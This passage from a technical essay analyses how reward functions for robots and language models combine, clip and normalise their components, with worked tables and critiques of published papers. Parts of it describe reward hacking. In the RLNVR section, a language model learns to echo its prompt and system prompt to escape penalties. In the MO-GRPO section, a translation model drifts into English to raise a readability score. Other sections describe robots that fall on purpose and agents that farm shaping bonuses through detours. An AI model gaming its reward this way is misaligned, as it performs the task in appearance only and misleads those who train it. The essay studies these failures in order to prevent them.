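The constant *c* determines how soon this happens. Margolis and Agrawal took the formula from *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (Ji, Mun and colleagues, 2022), which set *c* to 0.2. One extra point of penalty cuts the total by about 2% when *c* is 0.02 and by about 18% when it is 0.2. The two papers weight their penalties differently, so the larger *c* doesn't mean Ji and colleagues were stricter overall.

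Ji and colleagues' reward can fall below zero, although they write that the formula keeps it positive and discourages early termination. They group a term for the timing of each foot with the positive rewards, but this term can fall to −0.09 per foot when the robot should be standing still. If all four feet reach that value and the robot is following its commands very badly, the "positive" sum can drop below zero, and larger penalties would then raise the total. This should be rare, because the two command-following rewards can add up to 6.

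They also end the episode and give a reward of −10 when any part of the robot other than its knees and feet touches the ground. With positive totals at every other step, falling would already deprive the robot of future rewards, and the −10 adds a further penalty.

It is unclear how much the exponential form itself contributes. *Walk These Ways* used it for both the main controller and the baseline without gait penalties, so the comparison doesn't test the exponential form against a sum. The baseline followed speed commands better on flat ground, which suggests that the gait penalties still competed with the task even though they could not make the total negative.

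The form also brings back the incentive to prolong the episode. That is fine for walking, which has no natural end, but a robot that is supposed to reach a target and then stop might linger on the way.

### Changing what the agent gets at the end

Robotics papers from 2026 still treat early termination as a practical problem. The simplest remedy is a constant bonus for every step the robot survives. In the example of −0.2 per step, any bonus above 0.2 would make the reward per step positive. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to walk, includes such a bonus to discourage early termination and keep the total positive. *SafeExplorer* (2026) instead sets the minimum reward per step to zero for a four-legged robot.

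Another option is to make the final reward large enough to outweigh all the others. *Log2Motion* (2026), which trains a simulated body to reproduce touchscreen gestures, gives +1,000 for success and −1,000 for failure. Running out of time counts as failure, so the agent can't avoid the penalty by stalling. With a discount factor of 0.99, giving up would give a higher return only if the agent otherwise faced an average reward below −10 per step forever.

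Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) argue in their paper on AGILE, a workflow for training humanoid robots, that a fixed penalty for ending an episode is fragile. The penalty has to be lower than the value of every state in which an episode can end, or the agent "prefers dying over continuing". These values change during training, so a penalty that works at one stage may fail at another.

Their alternative adds the estimated value of carrying on to the last reward and then subtracts 5 for a bad ending such as a fall. A good ending, such as reaching a goal, adds 5, and a neutral one, such as a time limit, adds nothing. Leaving out the last step's own reward, a fall is worth:

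| Value of carrying on | Fall with a fixed penalty of −10 | Fall under the *AGILE* rule |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −10 | 0.99 × (−20) − 5 = −24.8 |
| +20 | −10 | 0.99 × 20 − 5 = 14.8 |

In the first row, falling is better than carrying on under the fixed penalty but worse under the *AGILE* rule. The rule works in both rows because it scores a fall relative to the return expected from carrying on, not relative to zero.

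A deduction of 5 is small next to a value of 20, but it compounds because training moves the final state's value towards a target that contains that same value. The repeated deductions add up to 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500, the effective shift that Zhao and colleagues report. The result resembles the artificial end state in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, except that the designer decides which endings are bad. It also depends on the value estimates, which are likely to be poor early in training.

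### A language model that learned to echo

Penalties pushed a language model into a different kind of escape in Krishnan and Evans (2025), *RLNVR*. They trained a small model with 0.5 billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles. Its reward was higher for posts that resembled successful posts by real people, and typically lay between 0.1 and 0.8. Krishnan and Evans then subtracted several penalties:

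| Problem | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Echoing the prompt | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Responses too similar to one another | 0.1 |
| Repetition within a response | 0.15 to 0.2 |
| Suspicious patterns, such as repeated symbols | 0.2 |
| Empty response | 0.2 |

A single post could incur several penalties at once. An original post worth 0.4 with penalties of 0.5 would score −0.1, less than a copied phrase worth 0.1 that the checks missed. The model began to echo its prompt, then its system prompt (the instructions it received with every task), and then any familiar text. Krishnan and Evans conclude that it had learned to avoid penalties instead of seeking rewards.

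They cut the penalties by 60–75%, which reduced the largest possible combined penalty from 2.8 to 0.85. But they also give 0.85 as the combined maximum of the original penalties. The lower figures in their list of penalties add up to 0.85 and the upper ones to 1.0, so the list may show the reduced penalties. They recommend keeping combined penalties below half of the typical positive reward. Even for a reward of 0.8, that limit is only 0.4, so the revised maximum of 0.85 is still too high.

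This case only partly resembles the robot that falls on purpose. Adding 1 to every total could stop a robot from falling, but it would have changed nothing here, because the model got one total per response and the training method subtracted the group's mean. The problem here was that real attempts could lose more to penalties than copying did, and smaller penalties narrow that gap.

It is hard to say how much the smaller penalties helped, because Krishnan and Evans also reworded the system prompt to stop the model from repeating it. They left testing each change separately for future work.

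*RoboHarness-RL* (2026) applies a similar limit with a clearer justification. It trains models that control robots from images and text, and penalises them for repeatedly asking for information without acting. A successful episode earns 1, and the penalty never exceeds 0.5, so every success scores at least 0.5 and every failure at most 0. Any limit below 1 would keep successes above failures. When every attempt in a group fails, the penalty still gives the model a reason to keep acting instead of stalling.

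## Clipping components, factors and totals

Capping a penalty, as *RoboHarness-RL* does, is one form of clipping, which replaces any value beyond a fixed bound with the bound itself. A designer can clip the total, the components before multiplying them, or only the multiplier applied to a base score. The rankings differ. If correctness and concision each score +1 or −1, replacing negative values with 0 gives the four answers these totals:

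| Answer | Product without clipping | Total clipped | Only concision clipped | Both components clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, short) | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (correct, long) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (wrong, short) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| D (wrong, long) | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Clipping the total leaves D tied with A for first place, because D's total was not negative. Clipping only concision stops the two penalties from cancelling, but D still outscores C because multiplying by 0 removes the penalty for being wrong. Clipping both components puts A alone at the top and leaves the other answers tied.

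### Clipping the total at zero

The robot-training code legged_gym, from ETH Zurich, has an option called "only positive rewards". It replaces negative totals with 0 so that a robot can't gain by falling over to avoid further negative rewards. LeggedGym-Ex, a related framework, has the same option. According to its guide *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, the code multiplies every term by its weight at each step, adds up the results and replaces the sum with 0 if it is negative.

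For the robot that gets −0.2 per step, the clip raises the return for walking forever from −20 to 0, the same as for falling immediately. This removes the incentive to fall, but the robot has no incentive to walk until some steps have positive totals.

The clip also makes totals of −0.1 and −5 equal, so the agent cannot learn which is worse. The guide's example weights are 1.0 and 0.5 for following speed and turning commands, and −0.0001 for the sum of squared joint torques. Suppose a robot applies the same torque at each of 12 joints, and no other terms matter:

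| Torque per joint (newton-metres) | Follows commands | Task reward | Torque penalty | Sum | Clipped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | perfectly | 1.5 | −0.48 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 40 | perfectly | 1.5 | −1.92 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 40 | hardly at all | 0 | −1.92 | −1.92 | 0 |
| 60 | hardly at all | 0 | −4.32 | −4.32 | 0 |

A robot in the bottom row earns nothing for reducing its torque to 40, and still earns nothing if it then learns to follow its commands perfectly. Its reward doesn't change until it has improved enough on both. Smaller penalties shrink this flat region, and LeggedGym-Ex advises designers to start with small ones.

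Clipping each step's total at zero can reverse the ranking of two behaviors over a whole episode. Suppose a lurching robot alternates between totals of +1 and −1, while a steady one gets 0.4 at every step. Over two steps, the lurching robot gets 0 and the steady one 0.8. With clipping, the lurching robot gets 1 and the steady one still gets 0.8. Because clipping turns every negative total into zero, however large the penalty, the agent can gain by concentrating its penalties in a few steps.

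The original legged_gym code clips the total reward before adding any penalty for falling, so this penalty still counts in full. LeggedGym-Ex also logs each term before clipping, which lets a designer check how large the penalties were.

A language model that gets one score per response has no later steps to avoid by ending an episode early, but some designers still clip its total at zero. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a single competition problem with the answer 117. A correct answer earned 1, and an answer of 118, which comes from counting one solution twice, earned 0.6. For any other response, a second model checked for five milestones in the reasoning, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25.

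They then subtracted 0.3 if the response went round in circles without reaching the right answer, and 0.5 if it did not end with an answer in the required box. The final reward was

$$r = \max(0,\; r_{\text{base}} + p_{\text{loop}} + p_{\text{format}})$$

Some possible responses show what the clip removes:

| Response | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| First four milestones, wrong answer in the box | 0.35 | 0.35 |
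| All five milestones, no box | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| First four milestones, no box | −0.15 | 0 |
| First two milestones, no box | −0.40 | 0 |
| No milestones, circular, no box | −0.80 | 0 |

A response that reaches the first four milestones but has no boxed answer gets a total reward of zero. The milestones were meant to reward partial progress, and the clip removes that reward for badly formatted responses. Leaving the total negative would have preserved the differences between these responses, and a method like GRPO would have worked with negative totals.

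The model learned despite the clip. Its success rate rose from about 4% to 92% with this reward, compared with 10% when only the correct answer earned anything. In another run, Clay and colleagues started from a model they had trained to avoid the correct answer. It never solved the problem, but its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most that a response without the correct answer can earn. By then, almost none of its responses can have been penalized, so the clip no longer mattered. Neither result shows whether training would have been faster without the clip.

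### Clipping components before multiplication

Clipping each component at zero before multiplying prevents two negative scores from producing a positive total. Scores of (−3, −3) then give 0 instead of 9, while scores of (2, 2) still give 4.

Clipping negative components to 0 gives many different responses the same total. Scores of (−3, −3), (−3, 5) and (−0.1, 5) all give 0, although the last pair is close to acceptable. If every response in a group has at least one negative component, all the totals are 0 and GRPO has nothing to learn from. The small constant in RE+AL's formula reduces the problem, but −3 and −0.1 are still treated the same because both have already become 0.

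Clipping each factor from below prevents two negative factors from giving a positive product only if the bound is zero or higher. A negative bound just limits how large that product can get. With a lower bound of −1, the pair (−3, −3) becomes (−1, −1), and the product falls from 9 to 1 but stays positive.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, tested a bound of −1, but their total is a sum, so the experiment concerns extreme values and not signs. They train language models to answer questions about long documents and to quote relevant passages while reasoning. A separate, fixed model scores each quoted passage *s* by how much easier it is to predict with the question *x* and document *c* than without them:

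$$r(s) = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}(s \mid x, c)}{\mathcal{L}(s)}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average prediction error per token. The score is 1 if the document makes the passage perfectly predictable and 0 if it makes no difference. If the document makes the passage harder to predict, the score is negative and has no lower limit. For example, if the error rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the score is −5. The total is the average score of the quoted passages, plus 1 for correct formatting and 2 for a correct answer.

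A well-formatted correct answer with a quotation score of −5 totals −2, less than the 1 that a well-formatted wrong answer gets with no quotations. If the quotation score is bounded below at −1, well-formatted correct answers score between 2 and 4, and well-formatted wrong ones between 0 and 2. No quotation score can then push a correct answer below a wrong one with the same formatting, because the reward for correctness is as large as the whole range of the quotation score.

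On LongBench v2, a set of questions about long texts, the bound raised the overall score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 36.23 to 36.98. Scores rose on all five subsets, by 0.56 to 1.04. But Yu and colleagues also re-evaluated one model trained without the bound, changing only the random seed for generating answers. Its overall score ranged from 35.79 to 37.77, a spread of 1.98 points, which is more than twice the 0.75-point gain. The bound seems to do no harm, but there is little evidence that it helps. Extreme scores may be rare, since a passage copied from a document is usually easier to predict with the document at hand.

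Yu and colleagues also tried a harsher version, replacing each passage's score with 1 if it exceeded 0.5 and with 0 otherwise. The overall score was 34.10, compared with 36.23 for the graded version, and a 4-billion-parameter model showed a similar drop, from 35.44 to 33.95. This could be because a two-valued score doesn't distinguish a vaguely relevant passage from the exact evidence, but the gaps are also not much larger than the variation between seeds.

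Clipping individual rewards is an old practice. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 when they trained agents on Atari games. Scores vary widely between games, and clipping let them use the same learning rate for every game. They acknowledged that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but both give a clipped reward of 1, so an agent trained this way may prefer two pellets to a ghost.

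### Clipping the multiplier

A designer can also clip only the multiplier and leave the base score unchanged. If the lower bound is zero or more, the multiplier never reverses the sign of the base score.

*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) uses such a multiplier to make agents explore games in which rewards are rare. The agent gets a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already seen in the current episode. A second measure, α, scales this bonus by how unfamiliar the state is over the whole of training:

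$$r_{\text{novelty}} = r_{\text{episode}} \times \min(\max(\alpha, 1), L)$$

The method calculates α by training a network to predict a fixed random function of each state. The prediction error tends to be large for unfamiliar states. α is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the error exceeds its average. The upper bound *L* is 5.

| Prediction error | α | Multiplier after clipping |
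|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below average | −1 | 1 |
| Half a standard deviation below average | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 3 | 3 |
| 6 standard deviations above average | 7 | 5 |

Without the lower bound, the multiplier in the first row would be −1. The bonus for novelty within the episode would become a penalty, and the agent would do better by revisiting the same places. The lower bound of 1 also keeps the within-episode bonus at full strength once the agent has become familiar with the whole game. However, with this bound, the agent has no signal to prefer a slightly familiar state to a very familiar one, and the upper bound removes the difference between very unfamiliar states.

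Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) clip a length factor in *L1*, which trains language models to keep their reasoning within a token limit stated in the prompt. Their reward for this task is

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n_{\text{limit}} - n) + \delta,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *n* is the number of tokens in the response. In this formula α is a constant that sets how fast the reward falls with length, and δ is the reward for a correct answer exactly at the limit. With α at 0.0003, δ at 0.5 and a limit of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer gets:

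| Tokens used | Length factor before clipping | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4,000 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 6,000 | −0.7 | 0 |

Without the clip, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens would score −0.1 and rank below any wrong answer. The clip raises its score to 0, which ties it with wrong answers. However, the model then gets no extra reward for cutting an overshoot from 4,000 tokens to 2,000, because both responses score 0. A moderate overshoot still gets a positive score, so the model can learn from it.

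The formula relies on the 1/0 correctness score as well as the clip. If wrong answers scored −1, the unclipped factor of −0.7 would give a 6,000-token wrong answer a reward of +0.7, more than a correct answer at the limit. Clipping the factor to 0 would reduce that reward to 0, but a 500-token wrong answer would get −0.95, so the model would still do better by making its wrong answers longer.

### A clipped bonus for correct answers

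In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) clip an additive reward bonus rather than a multiplier. A 1/0 score gives every correct response to a mathematics problem the same score. Their method favours the correct responses whose reasoning resembles an expert's solution from the training data.

For each correct response, the method computes a compact summary of how training on it would affect the model's output layer. It then measures the cosine similarity *b* between that summary and the one for the expert's solution, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The reward for a correct response is

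$$r = 1 + 0.5 \max(0,\; b - \bar{b}) + p$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the average similarity among the correct responses in the group and *p* is zero or a small negative penalty for bad formatting. A wrong response gets only *p*. Correctness therefore acts as a gate on both the base reward and the bonus.

Zheng and colleagues claim that, without the formatting penalty, the bonus never reduces the reward for a correct response below 1, and every correct response scores higher than every wrong one. Both claims follow from the formula. With the penalty, a badly formatted correct response still scores higher than a well-formatted wrong one as long as the penalty is smaller than 1.

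They call the clip essential to the guarantee, but at their default weight only the first part of the guarantee needs it. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so a response's similarity is less than 2 below the average. The default weight halves this gap to less than 1, so a correct response would stay above 0 even without the clip. Without the clip, a larger weight on the bonus could break this ordering.

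The first guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because GRPO trains on differences within the group. Suppose three responses are all correct and well formatted, with similarities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2:

| Similarity | Reward without clip | Advantage | Reward with clip | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.1 | +1.22 | 1.1 | +1.41 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.22 | 1.0 | −0.71 |

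With the clip, no reward falls below 1, but two correct responses still get negative advantages. The middle response gets a lower advantage than it would without the clip, because clipping raises the group's average. The clip also gives it the same reward as the response least like the expert's.

On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, adding the bonus to GRPO raised the first-try accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 8.00% to 9.17%, averaged over ten training runs. Accuracy also rose on the other three mathematics benchmarks. These gains come from the whole method, so they do not show what the clip contributes.

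### Bonuses that no longer cancel

Clipping can also make potential-based shaping exploitable. In this kind of shaping, bonuses for progress and penalties for setbacks cancel over an episode. If a robot gets +0.1 for a step towards its target and −0.1 for a step away, pacing back and forth earns nothing. Clipping each step's total reward at zero removes the −0.1, so the robot can earn 0.1 every two steps by pacing.

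A symmetrical clip causes a subtler version of the problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, train language models on tasks such as buying a product from a simulated online shop. A separate model reads each attempt and marks which of the task's conditions every step meets, breaks or repairs. The potential Φ is the share of conditions that currently hold, with less weight on any condition that depends on a broken one. The bonus at step *t* is

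$$\tilde{r}_t = \rho \;\text{clip}\big(\Phi(t) - \Phi(t-1),\; -\kappa,\; \kappa\big)$$

where ρ sets the size of the bonuses and κ is usually 0.3. Without clipping or discounting, the bonuses add up to ρ times the final potential, however the agent got there. With clipping, the sum can depend on the route.

Suppose a purchase in the shop task has five conditions: the type of product, the price, the size, the colour and the scent. The agent meets all five, then leaves the product's page without buying. Leaving undoes the three options it had selected, so the potential falls by 0.6, but the clip limits the penalty to 0.3. On another suitable product, the agent selects the options one at a time and earns 0.2 for each. With ρ = 1, the detour earns a net 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the agent can repeat it. Chen and colleagues accept that clipping can break the cancellation and do not claim that their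 bonuses preserve the optimal policy.

Clipping also gives too little reward to a step that meets several conditions at once. The results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters in the shop task are consistent with clipping being harmful there. GiGPO is the underlying training method without progress bonuses. A bound of 1 has no effect because the potential always lies between 0 and 1.

| Training | Purchases that meet every requirement | Average task score |
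|---|---|---|
| GiGPO alone | 65.9% | 84.9% |
| With bonuses, κ = 0.3 | 63.0% | 77.6% |
| With bonuses, κ = 1 | 67.7% | 85.8% |

Adding bonuses made the model worse than GiGPO alone with the tighter bound, but slightly better without effective clipping. The drop in task score is large, and another run with κ at 0.3 scored a similar 79.5%. However, the figures are averages over repeated evaluations of trained models, so they are little help in judging how much results vary between training runs. They are also not enough to tell whether the model learned to exploit detours or got too little credit for decisive steps.

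With the same bound of 0.3, success on simulated household tasks still rose from 86.9% to 96.9% after 500 training steps. The conditions in these tasks form short chains, such as finding an object, picking it up and putting it in the right place. The agent usually meets them one at a time, so each change in potential is about a third or less and the clip removes little.

One repair is to adjust the last step's reward so that the episode's discounted total equals the original reward again, as Chen and colleagues did in later shop experiments. The bonuses can then change when the agent receives credit, but not how much it receives overall.

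A simpler fix is to clip the potential before taking differences. The clipped potential is still a function of the state, so its changes still cancel. In the shop example, capping the potential at 0.8 would mean the agent gained no reward for meeting the fifth condition, but it would lose exactly as much by leaving the page as it could gain by selecting the options again.

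## Normalising components before they are combined

Clipping discards every difference beyond the bound. A designer can keep more of those differences by rescaling the components before combining them. Researchers call this normalisation, but they use the word for two operations with opposite effects on a product. Mapping a component onto a bounded positive scale, such as 0 to 1, removes the negative numbers that cause inversions. Standardisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, introduces negative numbers even if the component had none.

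### Multiplying standardised scores

For the four answers, correctness scores of 1 and 0 again standardise to +1 and −1. Their concision scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Answer | Correctness | Standardised | Concision | Standardised | Product of standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, short) | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| B (correct, long) | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
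| C (wrong, short) | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| D (wrong, long) | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 |

D ties with A, as it did when both components were scored +1 or −1. This time the raw scores were never negative, so multiplying them without normalising produces no inversion.

This problem is general, because standardising makes every below-average score negative. The average of the products across the group is the correlation between the two components. A response therefore gets a high total if it is far above average on both components or far below average on both.

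A designer who wants to standardise and then multiply can restore positive values in between. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester (2018), in *Fractal AI*, do this in a planning method that simulates many possible futures and scores each state by a product of rewards. They require every reward to be positive while the agent can still act and zero once it cannot. A robot's battery level meets this requirement, but a bank balance doesn't, because it can be negative. For such rewards they compute the standardised score *z* and then apply

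$$r = \begin{cases} e^{z} & \text{if } z \le 0 \\ 1 + \ln(1 + z) & \text{if } z > 0 \end{cases}$$

Both formulas give 1 at *z* = 0, and the result is always positive. A score of +1 becomes 1.69 and a score of −1 becomes 0.37, so the products for A, B, C and D are 2.87, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.14. D is last again, and B and C tie because standardising gave correctness and concision the same spread.

### Maps onto a positive scale

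The simplest positive map is min–max scaling:

$$r' = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

Min-max scaling works well if the bounds are fixed and known, as with an exam marked out of 40. But if the designer takes the bounds from the current group of responses, the worst response on each component always gets 0. For the four answers, concision becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, so the long correct answer B ties with both wrong answers at a total of 0.

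Some normalised components can still be negative. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lists the length terms that several training methods add to the reward. For correct answers, the term used to train the language model Kimi k1.5 is 0.5 minus the min–max normalised length, so it ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. This works when the term is added to the reward, as intended, but if it were multiplied by the reward instead, any correct answer longer than the midpoint of its group's range would get a negative total.

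A sigmoid suits components with no known limits, because it maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

$$r' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-r}}$$

The sigmoid flattens out at the extremes, so raw scores of 5 and 10 both come out above 0.99. Another method standardises each response's length before applying the sigmoid. This removes the negative values, but standardising exaggerates small differences. In a group of two, the longer answer gets 0.73 and the shorter one 0.27, whether their lengths are 102 and 100 tokens or 1,000 and 100.

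Li and colleagues' own method divides by the group's average length $\bar{\ell}$ and ignores the spread:

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, \ell / \bar{\ell}}$$

When α is 1, lengths of 100 and 102 tokens give almost equal factors of 0.502 and 0.498, while lengths of 100 and 1,000 tokens give factors of 0.85 and 0.35.

For errors, which have a natural best value of zero, roboticists often use an exponential. Kang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *RL + Model-based Control*, trained four-legged robots to copy reference motions that an optimiser computed during training. Their total is the product of seven scores, covering body height, body velocity, turning rate, foot positions, changes in the action, foot slip and tilt. Each score has the form

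$$r = \exp\left(-\left\|\frac{\text{error}}{\sigma}\right\|^2\right)$$

For body height σ is 0.05, presumably in metres:

| Height error | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.78 |
| 5 cm | 0.37 |
| 10 cm | 0.02 |
| 15 cm | 0.0001 |

As in the character-animation rewards, σ acts as a weight. For foot positions it is 0.15 forwards and 0.025 vertically, so placing a foot 2.5 cm too high reduces the reward as much as placing it 15 cm too far forward.

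The exponential is always positive, but it is nearly flat far from the target. Reducing the height error from 15 to 10 cm raises the reward by less than 0.02, even if the other six scores are perfect. Kang and colleagues start each episode in a pose from the reference motion, which probably helps because the robot begins where the reward is steep. They trained robots of different sizes with the same reward, but they credit this to the reference motions, which already account for each robot's build. The result is therefore not evidence that the same σ values would suit other tasks.

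### Penalty factors in *SCOPE-RL*

Penalties can also enter a product as 1 minus a bounded fraction, as in *SCOPE-RL*. A second language model labels each step of a correct solution as useful, mechanical, redundant, a needless reversal or an error. Wrong answers get 0, and correct ones get

$$R = S_u \cdot \prod_k (1 - \lambda_k r_k) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + 0.5 \ln(N + 1)}$$

Here $S_u$ is the share of useful steps, $r_k$ is the share of steps with the undesirable label *k*, and *N* is the number of steps. The constant $\lambda_k$ is 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant ones, 0.25 for reversals and 0.40 for errors.

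Suppose a solution has 20 steps: 12 useful, 3 mechanical, 3 redundant, 1 reversal and 1 error. The useful share is 0.6, the four penalty factors multiply to 0.93 and the length factor is 0.40, so the total is about 0.22. If one useful step became an error, the useful share would fall by 8% and the error factor by only 2%. A bad step therefore lowers the total mostly through $S_u$.

The paper justifies this design on the grounds that brevity could cancel out quality in a sum, while a single category could reduce the whole reward to zero in a pure product. The bounded factors prevent the second problem, since together they never fall below 0.6. But $S_u$ has no such floor, so a correct answer with no useful steps still gets the same reward as a wrong one.

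The paper also goes too far in claiming that shortening a solution helps only if the useful share is preserved. Cutting 20 steps to 10 raises the length factor by 15%, so with the penalty factors unchanged, the reward still rises if the useful share drops from 0.6 to 0.53.

The researchers tested the parts of the formula by removing them one at a time and training an 8-billion-parameter model from the same starting point each time. The accuracy is an average over four benchmarks.

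| Reward in the second stage of training | Accuracy | Useful steps | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full product | 66.35% | 64.52% | 5,815 |
| Without the useful share | 58.81% | 58.84% | 4,281 |
| Without the penalty factors | 60.86% | 61.00% | 5,328 |
| Without the length factor | 63.33% | 62.37% | 7,882 |
| No second stage | 65.86% | 60.73% | 6,948 |

Removing any part left the model less accurate than skipping the second stage. Without the useful share, the length factor varies more than anything else in the reward for correct answers, which is consistent with the short, inaccurate answers in that row. The five-point loss without the penalty factors is surprisingly large for such mild factors, so some of it may be variation between training runs. No row uses a sum in place of the product, so the argument against sums remains untested.

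The first stage comes closer to such a test. It splits hard problems into sub-questions and gives credit for a correct sub-answer only if the model also answered all the earlier ones correctly, which amounts to multiplying 1/0 gates. Average accuracy was 65.86% with this rule, compared with 60.19% when each correct sub-answer earned credit independently. The result supports using gates where each question builds on the one before, but provides little evidence about multiplying graded scores such as concision.

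### What counts as zero

Every positive map also fixes which level of performance scores 0. In a sum this doesn't matter, because adding a constant to a component adds the same amount to every response's total. In a product it can change the ranking:

| Rule | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.4) | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.8 | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.16 | (0.4, 0.4) |
| Product after adding 1 to each score | 2.09 | 1.96 | (0.9, 0.1) |
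| Product after adding 10 to each score | 110.09 | 108.16 | (0.9, 0.1) |

Expanding the product shows why. If the designer adds *k* to both scores, the total is

$$(x + k)(y + k) = k^2 + k(x + y) + xy$$

The term *k*² is the same for every response, and dividing by a positive *k* doesn't affect the ranking. The product therefore ranks responses by

$$x + y + \frac{xy}{k}$$

As *k* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and leaves the sum. In the example, the sums differ by 0.2 and the products by 0.07 in the other direction, so the ranking switches at *k* = 0.07/0.2 = 0.35. With more components, the terms after the constant and the sum shrink in the same way. GRPO's standardisation removes *k*² and the overall factor *k*, so with a large shift the advantages are almost the same as under plain addition.

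Shifting only *x* adds *ky* to the product, so a large *k* ranks responses by *y* alone. A designer who adds a constant to the +1/−1 correctness score before multiplying by concision gets these totals:

| Constant added | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | A, B, D, C |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A, B, then C and D tied |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | A, B, C, D |
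| 10 | 11 | 5.5 | 9 | 4.5 | A, C, B, D |

Only constants between 1 and 3 give the intended ordering. Below 1, wrong answers have negative scores. Above 3, the correctness scores are all positive but so close together in relative terms that a short wrong answer scores higher than a long correct one.

The safest place for zero is a level so bad that nothing else could make up for it. Examples are an empty battery and, in Derringer and Suich's formula, the minimum acceptable value of a tyre property. A zero assigned to the worst response in a group doesn't have this meaning, because that response may still be acceptable.

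Suppose two responses have raw scores of (1.9, 1.1) and (1.4, 1.4), and min–max scaling uses the group's minimum and maximum for each component. If a third response scores (1, 1), the products of the first two responses' scaled scores are 0.25 and 0.44. If it scores (0, 0), they are 0.79 and 0.74. The third response is worse than the other two on both components, yet its scores determine which of those two ranks first.

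### Standardising before adding

Standardised components can't cause the same problem in a sum, because raising one always raises the total. Adding the four answers' standardised scores gives 2, 0, 0 and −2, so B and C tie. Giving concision a weight of 0.5 changes the totals to 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which puts the answers in the intended order.

Ordinary GRPO works the other way round. It adds the raw components and standardises only the total, so the component that varies most has the most influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how closely the advantage follows each component. Within a large group the advantage is a shifted and rescaled copy of the total, so its correlation with component $R_i$ is

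$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\, \sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the component's standard deviation and σ is that of the total. If the components are uncorrelated, this is just $\sigma_i/\sigma$. For two components with standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ is √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The agent would learn almost entirely from the second component.

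MO-GRPO standardises each component within the group and then adds:

$$A = \sum_i \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}$$

Both correlations become 1/√2, or 0.71. The units no longer matter either, since multiplying a component by a positive number or adding a constant leaves its standardised score unchanged.

Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more. A separate language model then compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained one. These are the results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

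| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Under GRPO, the model scored well on readability by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it wrote in English. Similarly, with Chinese, 68.7% of outputs were not in Chinese after GRPO, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

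Much of this gap came from a flaw in the readability reward. When the researchers heavily penalised text that wasn't in Chinese, the figures fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the judge preferred the two trained models to the untrained one at similar rates (71.5% and 74.0%). Standardising with a fixed mean and standard deviation from older data also prevented the problem in Japanese. Choosing a sensible scale seems to matter more than recomputing it for every group.

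MO-GRPO did little when the rewards conflicted. In a test on general instructions, one reward came from a reward model that tends to favour long answers, and the other was for staying near a reference length. Both scores ended almost where they started. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome, but it could also mean that the trained model learned very little. If two components are perfectly opposed, their standardised scores cancel exactly.

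### What *GDPO* adds

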